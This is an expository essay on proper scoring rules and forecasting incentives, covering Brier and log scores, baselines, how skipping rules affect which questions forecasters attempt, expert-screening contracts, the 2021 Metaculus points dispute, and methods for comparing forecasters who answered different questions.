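# Rewarding forecasters for tackling hard questions without rewarding reckless guessing

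## What a proper scoring rule pays an honest forecaster

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. No single outcome can prove such a forecast right or wrong, since it rains on some of the days when 20% was the right forecast. People who grade or pay forecasters, such as weather services and the organisers of prediction tournaments, therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a score from the stated probability and the outcome. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a tournament that the mathematics department at York has run for many years, in which entrants submit probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each football World Cup match.

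A badly chosen payment rule makes it profitable for forecasters to state something other than their real opinion. Statisticians solved this problem decades ago with formulas, called proper scoring rules, under which honesty earns the most on average. But an honest forecaster can still do best by sticking to easy questions, and a sponsor who tries to fix this by paying for attempts may end up paying for empty guesses.

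Meteorologists recognized early that a grading system can discourage honest forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who chose their forecasts to suit the grading system, because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the grade than to work out the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He wrote that a satisfactory scheme should influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He doubted that this was possible in general, but thought it possible when forecasts are probabilities.

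### Why the obvious rule fails

The most natural rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% gets 0.8 points if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. The *Scores FAQ* on the forecasting website Metaculus uses a die to show that this rule rewards exaggeration. The honest forecast that a fair die will land on six is one in six, or about 17%. That forecast gets 0.83 on five of the faces and 0.17 on the other, an average of 0.72. Saying 5% gets 0.95 on five faces and 0.05 on the other, an average of 0.80. Each point of probability moved from "six" to "not six" gains on five faces and loses the same amount on only one, so the forecaster gets the best average, 0.83, by saying 0%.

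Healy's lecture slides on eliciting beliefs, *ExpEcon Methods*, give the general result that under this linear rule, anyone whose belief is below 50% should report 0%, and anyone whose belief is above 50% should report 100%.

A scoring rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The expected score is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. They also give an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It gives one point whenever the outcome the forecaster called most likely happens, so someone who believes 60% can report 99% without lowering their expected score.

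### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a loss, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

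and multiplying this out and regrouping gives

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is the expected loss a forecaster adds by reporting a probability q that differs from their belief p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. The first term is the loss an honest forecaster still expects, and no choice of report can reduce it. It is 0.09 for a belief of 90%, 0.24 for 60% and 0.25 for 50%.

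Brier added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles all these figures. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time, which Brier supposed might be the long-run average, scores 0.44. The actual forecasts in his table varied from occasion to occasion and scored 0.19.

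The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. On the die question, the honest 17% now has the best average, at −0.45 against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%. The log score differs from the Brier score most on confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 99.9% instead of 99% lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, but raises the Brier loss only from 0.98 to just under 1. Complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores negative infinity. Metaculus, whose scores all build on the log score, keeps losses finite by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

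### Why more certain forecasters expect more

The honest expected score, G(p), is what a forecaster with belief p expects to earn by reporting p. When the Brier loss is negated to make it a reward, G(p) is −p(1 − p). Its graph is a shallow bowl, with a minimum of −0.25 at 50% and a value of zero at 0% and 100%. The log score also gives a bowl, with values of −0.69 at 50%, −0.67 at 60% and −0.33 at 90%.

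Every proper rule has a curve like this. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the curve, G, must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. They also prove the converse, that any convex curve yields a proper rule, whose payoffs come from the curve's tangents. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for questions with finitely many outcomes in 1956.

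Healy's presentation of the statistician Leonard Savage's work shows why most clearly. Each possible report amounts to a bet with two payoffs, one if the event happens and one if it does not. The expected value of any single bet is a straight line when plotted against the belief p. Under a proper rule, an honest report always gives the forecaster the bet with the highest expected value for their belief. G is therefore the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which can bend upwards but never downwards.

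Free information therefore never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster at 50% is about to learn a fact that is equally likely to move them to 90% or 10%. Their expected Brier loss drops from 0.25 to 0.09. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who can flip a coin of unknown bias for practice before predicting the flip that counts. Under any strictly proper rule, each extra practice flip raises the expected reward, before subtracting the cost of the flip.

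Under proper rules that treat yes and no alike, an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest at 50%, and a forecaster further from 50% expects a score at least as high as one who is nearer. Convexity alone does not guarantee this. Other proper rules put the lowest expected score elsewhere, for instance at a known base rate.

### What a fixed amount changes, and what it leaves alone

*The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) shows that the forecaster's best report stays the same if the sponsor multiplies the whole score by a positive constant or adds an amount to it. The added amount may depend on the outcome but not on the report. These changes can, however, raise or lower the expected score.

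If the sponsor pays a fixed amount for entering, subtracts the Brier loss, and pays nothing to those who skip the question, an honest forecaster who enters expects to earn the fixed amount minus their expected Brier loss.

| Honest belief | No fixed amount | Fixed amount of 0.25 | Fixed amount of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 60% | −0.24 | +0.01 | +0.76 |
| 90% | −0.09 | +0.16 | +0.91 |

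In every column, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. But with no fixed amount added to the score, even a forecaster who is 90% confident does better by skipping the question. If the fixed amount is 1, someone who knows nothing earns 0.75 points per question by answering "50%".

The middle column scores forecasters against a baseline, a reference forecast (here 50%) that earns zero. Metaculus's Baseline score does the same on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a forecaster who believes 80% and says so expects +28 points, while saying 90% lowers the expected score to +21 and saying 99% lowers it to −34. With the Brier version, an honest forecaster with belief p expects to beat a baseline forecast b by (p − b)². The expected reward therefore grows with the distance between the forecaster's belief and the baseline, and is zero for a forecaster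 who has nothing to add to the baseline.

Dawid calls rules that differ only in these ways equivalent, and remarks that for most purposes they need not be distinguished. That is reasonable when the forecaster has to answer, but if the forecaster can decline to answer, the fixed amount determines whether they make a forecast.

So a reward scheme affects three separate decisions. The shape of the rule determines what a forecaster reports. Whether they attempt the question depends on how the reward compares with what they would earn by skipping it, which the rules for skipped questions determine. How hard they work depends on how much the extra information would raise their expected score, compared with the effort of getting it. Using the middle column again, suppose a day of research would move a forecaster from 50% to either 90% or 10%, and they would want 0.20 points for the day. The research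 adds only 0.16 to their expected score, so they don't do it. If the sponsor doubles every payoff, the research adds 0.32 and they do it. Both schemes are strictly proper and the forecaster is honest under both, but the sponsor gets a forecast of 50% under the first and 90% or 10% under the second.

Savage saw this in a 1971 paper on eliciting probabilities. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on the paper's closing section, reproduces long passages of it. Savage wrote that larger possible swings in the expert's wealth motivate the expert "to reflect hard and well before answering" and need not raise the expected fee. But large swings also bring in the expert's attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes gambling will shade their reports away from their real probabilities to make the payoff safer. Savage hoped for small or purely symbolic scoring payments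 on top of the expert's usual fee. Properness therefore settles only what to report, and only for a forecaster who wants the highest average score.

### Four things people mean by a hard question

Some questions are hard because the outcome is close to chance. Even the most skilled forecaster can't expect a Brier loss below 0.25 on a fair coin, and many questions about the world are not much more predictable. When the Weather Bureau tried Brier's score on rain forecasts, he attributed part of the early criticism to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

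Other questions look like coin flips until someone researches them. Neyman and colleagues give the example of predicting which of two advertisements a user will click. With no effort, the forecaster says 50%. Asking members of their household or paying a crowd of strangers to choose would each improve the estimate, but would take effort or money. Before any research, the question has the same expected score as a coin flip, but unlike a coin flip, it can be forecast better with more work. How to compensate forecasters for that work and expense is a separate question.

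A question can also be hard because it has many possible answers. A forecaster who knows nothing and spreads probability evenly puts 50% on the truth when there are two options, for a log score of −0.69, but only 12.5% when there are eight, for a score of −2.08. Metaculus compensates by setting the baseline at one divided by the number of options, so an even spread always earns zero. This works only if somebody has written out the options, and a question such as "who wrote this letter?" comes with no list. AI systems that must supply both an answer and their confidence in it face the same difficulty.

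Other questions are hard because the crowd is wrong. A forecaster has to see what other people have missed and be willing to say it, even if the event itself is not uncertain. A raw score gives no extra reward for this. An honest 90% forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.09 whether or not others agree. Metaculus also has a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and each of the others'. If all the others say 30%, a forecaster who believes and reports 90% expects a score of about +79. If the others also say 90%, the expected score is zero.

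Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores from different sets of questions reflect both how well the forecaster did and how predictable the events were, so the same weather forecaster can look good in one season and poor in another.

### Why attempt them

An honest forecaster who picks questions by expected raw score will drift towards those whose answers are already nearly certain, which are usually the ones where a sponsor least needs help. Brier noted the old complaint that the best forecasts by the official score may not be the most useful ones. In the passages Sono reproduces from Savage, the examples are all cases of real doubt: whether a lawyer thinks it better to settle out of court, or whether a geologist thinks there is oil at the bottom of a deep hole. Moving from 50% to 65% on the oil could easily determine whether to drill, but it lowers the expected Brier loss only from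 0.25 to about 0.23.

Savage also saw that some of the most useful forecasts are never scored. If the geologist's low estimate persuades the company not to drill, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right. He thought this problem was widespread, and his other examples included surgery that was never attempted and products that were never marketed.

Forecasters have their own reason to attempt hard questions, since they learn from the results. Savage reported that people who had experimented with scoring rules generally felt that frequent practice helped them overcome vagueness and reach their own probabilities faster and more accurately, though he admitted that this would be difficult to test. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, discusses how to design such practice. The aim is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how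 often the events happen. Greenberg argues that properness is not enough for this, because other features of a rule may affect how efficiently people learn from it.

In Brier's example of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more. A forecaster who had made forecasts only on plainly dry days would have had a better average score, but could not have learned that their high forecasts were too high.

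## How the score for skipping a question decides who attempts it

Every scoring scheme gives some score for skipping a question, even if nobody wrote one down. If the sponsor adds up each forecaster's scores, a skipped question counts as zero. If the sponsor averages them, a skipped question leaves the average unchanged, so it counts the same as a score equal to the forecaster's current average. The sponsor's choice of whether to add or average, and of which forecast earns zero, therefore influences which questions people skip.

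### Averages and sums

Suppose a forecaster has answered ten questions, each with 90% confidence, for an expected Brier loss of 0.09 per question. They then answer five harder questions, on which their honest confidence is only 60%, for an expected loss of 0.24 each. This raises their expected total loss from 0.9 to 2.1 and their expected average from 0.09 to 0.14. The sponsor gains five forecasts that are better than a coin flip, but the forecaster drops down the leaderboard for providing them.

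If a forecaster's average score is 0.09, answering another question improves their expected ranking only if they are more than 90% sure of the answer. Each time they drop a hard question, their average improves, so they have to be even surer of the remaining questions for answering them to help. They get the best expected average by answering only the question they are surest of.

Summing scores above a baseline avoids this problem. Suppose the sponsor pays 0.25 minus the Brier loss, so that a forecast of 50% earns zero. The ten easy questions then have an expected total of 1.60, and also answering the five hard ones raises it to 1.65.

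Averages also favour people who were lucky on a few questions. When Metaculus redesigned its leaderboards in 2023, it first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, which compares each forecaster with others on the same question. The winners had predicted fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky. Metaculus then tried requiring at least 30 questions, and all the winners had predicted between 30 and 40. It finally decided to average everyone's scores over at least 40 questions, counting any missing ones as 0.

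This padding makes the average behave like a sum for anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions, because their total is always divided by 40. A forecaster with 20 questions and an average of +20 has a padded average of +10, and one more question with an expected score of +5 raises it slightly. For someone who has answered 60 questions with the same average, that question lowers the average from +20 to about +19.8. Metaculus acknowledged that strategic users might avoid some questions for this reason. One of its ideas was to let forecasters irrevocably exclude a question from their average before making their first prediction on it.

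The same averaging discouraged people from joining a question late. Someone who joined halfway through and forecast as well as usual earned half their usual score on it, but the question still counted in full toward their average. Since 2024, each question has counted in proportion to how long the forecaster had an active prediction on it, and the padding now stops at the equivalent of 30 full questions, according to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*.

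### Zero at 50%

Metaculus's other accuracy leaderboard adds up Baseline scores. On a yes-or-no question the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Each halving of p costs 100 points, so the lowest forecast Metaculus accepts, 0.1%, scores −897 if that outcome happens.

| Honest belief | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
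| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +3 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +53 |

Skipping earns 0, so an honest attempt never lowers the expected total. In the earlier example, the ten easy questions have an expected total of 531 points, and the five hard ones add about 15.

That is a very small reward for a third of the questions. The expected score for a question at 90% is about eighteen times that for one at 60%, so a forecaster with limited time will still look for easy questions. Hard questions are also risky. Someone who makes well-calibrated 60% forecasts on 100 unrelated questions expects about 290 points but has nearly a one-in-five chance of finishing below zero.

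The zero point also affects when people forecast. Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before a user's first forecast as 0. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A user who enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth earns 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68 on the five days, for an average of +27. Anyone who expects to score above zero therefore has an incentive to start as early as possible.

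Metaculus wanted a score that users could reliably increase with time, effort and skill. It chose a flat baseline partly because such a baseline is easy to beat, even on difficult questions. As of November 2023, the average Baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +13.

But common knowledge often puts the probability far from 50%. Suppose a question asks whether a large earthquake will hit a certain region this year, and historical records give a rate of 5%. Anyone who enters 5% expects to score +71 for copying a number that the sponsor could have looked up. A forecaster who honestly enters 80% on a question that people disagree about expects only +28.

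### Zero at the base rate

The sponsor can fix this by subtracting from each forecaster's score the score that a forecast of the base rate would have earned on the actual outcome. Forecasters still maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and someone who enters the base rate of 5% on the earthquake question now gets zero whatever happens. A seismologist who has good reason to believe the probability is 20% expects to score +20.

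With this change, expected pay equals the information the forecaster adds. Call the base rate b, and suppose the forecaster starts there and moves to some other belief p after studying the question. They might move up or down, but if they reason correctly their possible new beliefs average out to b. At belief p they expect G(p), the honest expected score, minus what the base rate would be expected to score if p is right. Plotted against p, that second amount is a straight line that touches the curve G at b. Because it is a straight line, its average over all the beliefs the forecaster might end up with is its value at b, which is G(b). So, before the forecaster has learned anything,

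expected pay = average of G(p) − G(b).

With the Baseline formula, a forecaster's research is expected to raise an honest score by 100 times the information gained, measured in bits. If the base rate is 50% and research will move the forecast to either 90% or 10%, it provides 0.53 bits and raises the expected score by 53 points.

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, designed a family of scoring rules to reward forecasters for tackling hard questions. He observed that the rules in use all had their lowest expected score at a probability of one-half, which gives better scores to forecasters in places with predictable weather. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, saying 2% every day has an expected Brier loss of about 0.02 (lower is better). In a town where it rains on half of all days, saying 50% every day takes no more skill but has an expected loss of 0.25. Winkler's asymmetric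 rules move the lowest expected score away from one-half, and he applied a quadratic version to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

The quadratic rule divides a forecast's improvement in Brier loss over the base rate c by the largest improvement possible in that direction, which is (1 − c)² for forecasts above c and c² for forecasts below it. Forecasting the base rate therefore scores 0, and a correct, fully certain forecast scores 1, whatever the value of c. An honest forecaster with belief p expects a score of ((p − c)/(1 − c))² if p is above c and ((c − p)/c)² if it is below.

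When events are rare, the division can have the odd effect of rewarding a small cut to the forecast more than a large increase. If the base rate is 10%, a forecaster who lowers the forecast to 5% expects a score of 0.25, while one who raises it to 50% expects 0.20. Without the division, they would expect 0.0025 and 0.16. A sponsor who mainly wants warnings of rare storms should probably leave the division out.

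All of this requires a base rate. Weather services can calculate one from decades of records, but there are no comparable records of how often treaties like the one under negotiation get signed. If the sponsor sets the baseline carelessly, anyone who knows a better one can gain points easily. The crowd's current forecast can serve as the baseline instead. Describing its old points system, Metaculus noted that subtracting the log score of the community's forecast gives exactly zero to a player who submits the same forecast.

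### Why forecasters have to be able to lose

Under every baseline rule, a forecaster can end up with a negative score. Negative scores are easy to handle with points but awkward with money, because a sponsor who recruits strangers online can't easily collect from those who predict badly. The sponsor might raise every payment until none is negative, but then, if the rule is strictly proper, people who know only the base rate will make money.

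Suppose someone knows only the base rate b, which is neither 0% nor 100%, and reports it. If the scoring rule is strictly proper and never pays a negative amount, their expected payment must be positive. To see why, let the payment be x if the event happens and y if it doesn't. Since neither is negative, the expected payment can be zero only if x and y are both zero. Every other report would then do at least as well, but strict properness requires every other report to do worse.

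Giving up strictness doesn't help, because if reporting b earns nothing and no other report has a higher expected payment, then every report must earn nothing.

Forecasters who know only the base rate can also earn a lot. Suppose the sponsor pays $100 for a forecast that was certain and correct. On a question with a base rate of 50%, these forecasters could claim to be certain and collect $100 half the time, so a proper rule must pay at least $50 on average for an honest report of 50%. On the earthquake question, they could say "certainly not" and be right 95% of the time, so an honest report of 5% must earn at least $95 on average. Someone who could foresee every earthquake would get $100, at most $5 more than someone who had only looked up the records. Doubling the payments would double this difference, but it would also double the payment for looking up the records.

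The sponsor can avoid this by requiring a deposit or charging an entry fee, so that entrants can lose money again. Or the sponsor can pay everyone who enters but restrict who is allowed to enter. An examiner who gives partial credit for "I don't know" also changes the choice between answering and skipping, by making skipping worth more.

### Contracts that only experts accept

Economists have asked whether a sponsor can offer a contract that experts accept and ignorant people turn down. In the standard story, Alice wants a forecast and Bob says he is an expert. Alice's contract sets a payment, possibly negative, for each combination of report and outcome, and Bob gets nothing if he refuses it. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) starts from a discouraging result by Olszewski and Sandroni (2007). In general, if a contract guarantees an informed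 expert a positive payoff, someone who knows nothing also has a strategy that guarantees one.

If Alice has no idea what an expert might believe, she has to make her contract worth accepting at every belief, including 50%. An ignorant Bob who thinks the chance is 50% then has just as much reason to accept as an expert who has studied the question for a year and concluded 50%. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that under any such contract, Bob can avoid an expected loss even without a definite belief, by choosing his report at random in a way that works whatever the true probability is.

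Babaioff and colleagues reply that an expert of this kind may not be worth hiring. If Alice already thought 50%, an expert who reports 50% has not helped her decide. They show that she can screen out uninformed people if she only needs to attract experts who are useful to her decision.

Under a Brier score with a baseline of 50% and an entry fee of 0.04, someone with belief p expects to score (p − 0.5)² − 0.04. A geologist who knows whether the chance of oil is 80% or 20% expects to gain 0.05. Someone who has no idea which it is, and so believes 50%, expects to lose 0.04 and stays away. This works only if there is a gap in the range of probabilities that experts might report, and the average of those probabilities, which is all an ignorant person has to go on, falls in that gap. Babaioff and colleagues' conditions for screening concern gaps of this sort.

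On hard questions, good forecasters often arrive at probabilities between 30% and 70%, and this scoring rule leads everyone in that range to skip. That includes a geologist whose careful and honest forecast of 65% could decide whether the company drills.

Whitmeyer and Zhang define expertise differently, as the ability to acquire information. In their contract, Bob receives a fixed payment, names the outcome he considers least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. In their numerical example, retold here as a drug trial, one theory gives the trial a 75% chance of success and a rival theory gives it 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that identifies the right theory three times out of four, but a charlatan, their word for someone who can't acquire information, can't run one.

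Suppose the payment is $75, the penalty is $160 and the pilot study costs $10. A charlatan who thinks both theories equally likely will pay the penalty half the time and expects to lose $5. An expert who starts with the same opinion can run the study, which lowers the chance of paying the penalty to three in eight. After paying for the study, the expert expects to gain $5. The expert therefore accepts the contract and the charlatan declines it, even though both would have given the same forecast on the day they were hired.

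But it doesn't stop a charlatan who is convinced that one of the theories is right. He thinks the risk of the penalty is only 25%, expects to make $35, and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can turn away every charlatan, because a charlatan might hold any belief that an expert might hold. The contract deters people who know they are ignorant but not the overconfident, which is a serious limitation for a sponsor worried about reckless guessing. Alice also needs to know roughly how much research costs and how much it helps, and Bob has to be willing to risk a large penalty for a small expected gain.

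Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, use a second expert to discourage the ignorant. Each expert receives the difference between their own Brier score and their rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert expects to earn the squared distance between the two forecasts plus the bonus, which is always positive. An uninformed one has to worry that the rival knows the true probability. If the truth might be 30% or 70%, the safest report is 50%, which loses 0.04 to a rival who knows. Any bonus smaller than 0.04 then makes the worst case a loss. (The formula in the paper's proof would set the bonus at 0.08 here, which is too high, but the argument works with a smaller one.)

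Barreras and Riascos seem to overstate their result when they suggest that it concludes the debate about screening. Their uninformed experts judge a contract entirely by its worst case, which reckless guessers are unlikely to do. Barreras and Riascos also acknowledge that two uninformed experts who submit the same forecast will both collect the bonus.

### The 2021 dispute over Metaculus points

In February 2021 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz joined Metaculus because he thought its 90% forecast on US authorisation of the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine was far too low. After looking at how many points the site offered for different predictions, he concluded that "the points don't matter" and that he was probably done with the site (Mowshowitz, 2021, *Covid 2/11: As Expected*).

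Ross Rheingans-Yoo wrote about the problem in more detail, and Scott Alexander summarised the argument in *Mantic Monday* (2021). The complaint was that the points, which everyone agreed were proper, gave people bad incentives when deciding whether to predict and how hard to work. On many questions, users could gain points even if their prediction was as wrong as possible. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who spent an hour researching one.

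The old points system is part of the explanation. According to Metaculus, it combined a score that ignored other players with one that compared each player with all the others. A player whose forecast falls in the middle of a disagreement can win that comparison whatever happens. Suppose half the players say 30% and half say 70%. A player who says 50% has a log score of −0.69 under either outcome, while the others average −0.78. The comparison also carried more weight on questions with more predictions, about 2.6 times as much with 100 as with 20. So the points from forecasting in the middle could be greatest on popular questions, which least needed another forecast.

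Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied on 27 February with *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). In Alexander's account, Aguirre argued that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that slightly positive average rewards encourage them to make more. Accurate users still earn many more points. Aguirre also argued that people who want points without doing any work should copy the community forecast, which leaves that forecast unchanged.

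Aguirre was right about copying. A proper scoring rule gives lazy users no reason to push good forecasts in random directions, which Alexander had worried they would do. Under the current Baseline score, someone who enters a random number between 0% and 100% loses about 44 points per question on average.

Copying still does some damage. As Alexander pointed out, a thousand people who all say 35.8% make the forecast look much more certain than it is. Copied forecasts can also go out of date, since people who entered them for easy points may not update them when the news changes. Metaculus reduces the problem by hiding the community forecast when a question opens, usually for two or three days.

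Rheingans-Yoo and Mowshowitz were right that Metaculus points were a poor measure of forecasting skill. A high total could come from skill or from entering many forecasts with little thought, and careful forecasters had reason to feel that their work didn't count. Alexander said he felt this way, although he accepted that Metaculus might reasonably care more about good forecasts than about ranking people. He contrasted Metaculus with PredictIt, a betting market where people make money only by beating other bettors. That discourages empty guesses, but it gives people who agree with the current price no reason to take part.

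Aguirre's case for rewarding participation is much stronger for points than for cash. Metaculus can hand out as many points as it likes, but a sponsor who rewarded participation with cash would spend much of the budget on people who had copied the crowd. Metaculus's mistake was to reward participation and accuracy with the same points, so nobody could tell from a user's total whether the user had forecast accurately or just participated a lot.

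In 2023 Metaculus replaced its points system with separate Baseline and Peer leaderboards. Metaculus said the Baseline total kept one of the old system's most appealing properties, which is that users who share more accurate predictions get higher scores. The Baseline total also kept some of the reward for copying the crowd. If the crowd's forecast is 90% and well calibrated, someone who copies it will score 53 points on average, the same as someone who reached 90% through research.

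## Comparing forecasters who chose different questions

People who hire forecasters or rely on their advice want to know who has the better track record. Average scores are a poor guide when two forecasters answered different questions, because one set may have been harder. A sponsor could avoid this problem by requiring everyone to answer every question, but volunteers with limited time choose which ones to answer. In the 2018 season of a US government tournament, the 326 people who made five or more forecasts on one research team's site answered an average of 14 of the 188 questions.

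### Who answers which questions

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, consider it safe to assume that forecasters choose questions strategically, answering those that look easy or that cover subjects they know. The forecasters' average Brier scores then tend to exaggerate their expertise.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, investigated whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. They extended a statistical model that estimates people's skill from their forecasts to include which questions each person answered. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and the researchers concluded that people's choices can provide information about their skill that their forecasts alone do not.

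This doesn't fit the suspicion that people mostly look skilled because they answer only a few easy questions. But people who answer many questions may still prefer easy ones, and they may just have more interest or free time. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could be a new way to encourage participation. If a sponsor started treating the number of answers as evidence of skill, though, people could raise their count by entering careless forecasts, which would make it a less reliable sign of skill.

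Skipping questions can also be a sign of skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters. One is how often a person skips questions that have no correct answer. An average score can't distinguish someone who recognises that a question is unanswerable from someone who avoids anything difficult.

### The dispute over training and teams

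In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the tournament, trained some of its volunteers in probability and put some in teams. Trained volunteers learned to look at how often similar events had happened, average several predictions where they could, and watch for overconfidence. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate each year than untrained ones.

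Volunteers could answer whichever questions they liked, at any time while a question was open. Most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. A month before the deadline, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier loss of 0.21. If they wait until the last week, when the news would justify 90% confidence, they expect a loss of 0.09. A training course could therefore improve people's scores just by teaching them to wait.

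Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two years of the tournament. Their model separated people's underlying forecasting ability from their habits in choosing questions and timing their answers. Once they controlled for such factors, the benefits of training and teams shrank, largely disappeared or in some cases reversed. They also found that traits associated with strategic answering distinguished superforecasters, the project's top performers, from other people. This makes it hard to know what superforecasters are better at.

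Barbara Mellers, who led the original study, disagrees. She argues in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that accurate forecasters must be skilled at choosing questions and deciding when to answer.

Neither side denies that trained people got better scores. They disagree about which part of the improvement should count, and the answer depends on what the sponsor needs. An intelligence agency that assigns questions to its analysts gains nothing from their talent for picking questions. That talent is worth a good deal to a magazine that lets a columnist choose what to predict, provided that its readers care about the topics.

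The statistical controls could also have removed real benefits. Suppose training teaches people to check the news more often, so they make more forecasts close to the deadline. A model that controls for timing would exclude that improvement from the estimated effect of training. On the other hand, a late forecast is often less useful to the sponsor, and the original scores did not reward early forecasts.

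Mellers proposed an experiment with Hauenstein and colleagues in which everyone would forecast every question during the same period. This would test whether training and teams improve forecasts on assigned questions, but not whether choosing questions well is a skill, because nobody would be choosing. Testing that would require people to answer some questions they had picked and some they had not.

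### Subtracting the crowd's score

When people have already chosen their own questions, the simplest correction is to compare each forecast's score with other people's scores on the same question. Suppose Ana answers two questions that most people find easy, and Ben answers two that most people find hard. The table shows the Brier losses of their forecasts and of the crowd's forecasts, where lower is better.

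| Question | Event happened? | Crowd's forecast | Crowd's loss | Individual forecast | Individual loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | Ana, 80% | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | Ana, 30% | 0.09 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | Ben, 60% | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| 4 | No | 50% | 0.25 | Ben, 40% | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Ana's average loss is 0.065 and Ben's is 0.16, so Ana ranks first on raw scores. But Ana did worse than the crowd on both of her questions, by an average of 0.04. Ben did better than the crowd on both of his, by an average of 0.145, so he ranks first after the adjustment.

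The adjustment leaves Ben's best report unchanged, because the crowd's loss doesn't depend on what he says. But it doesn't remove luck, and two questions are far too few to judge anyone. If the event in question 3 had not happened, Ben would have lost to the crowd by 0.20 on that question and been slightly behind overall.

Metaculus's Peer score similarly compares a forecaster's log score with the average of everyone else's. Metaculus points out that the Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so one person's score can rise only if someone else's falls.

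A Peer score therefore depends on who else answered. Suppose a forecaster says 80% and the event happens. The forecaster gets 0 if everyone else is an expert who also said 80%, but +47 if everyone else is a beginner who said 50%. This rewards forecasters for choosing questions that attract weak competition, which might be quite easy ones.

Forecasters can also expect to beat the average participant by copying the crowd, even though this adds no information. Metaculus notes that its community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, has a positive Peer score because it is more accurate than most of the individuals who contribute to it.

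Researchers sometimes also divide each difference by the spread of scores on that question, so that questions with widely varying scores don't dominate the average. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe this standardised Brier score, and the Good Judgment Project's researchers used versions of it. It is useful for analysing old forecasts, but paying people by it can reward them for exaggerating. Suppose half of a large crowd says 50% and half says 90%. If the event happens, the crowd's losses are 0.25 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If it doesn't, they are 0.25 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Dividing by the smaller number makes differences in loss count more than twice as much when the event happens. Someone who thinks the probability is 70% and knows how the crowd is divided then gets the best expected score by saying about 84%.

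### What a relative score rewards

A relative score rewards forecasters for finding questions on which the crowd is wrong. They may gain nothing from a question that is hard for everyone. The table shows the Peer score a forecaster expects from reporting honestly when everyone else gives the same forecast.

| Everyone else says | The forecaster believes | Expected Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
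| 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | +5 |
| 95% | 80% | +14 |

The first row could be a coin flip, which no longer counts against the forecaster as it would under a raw Brier score. The largest gain is in the last row, where the crowd is nearly certain of the answer. That gain is about three times the one in the third row, which might represent a geologist who has found a useful clue on a difficult question.

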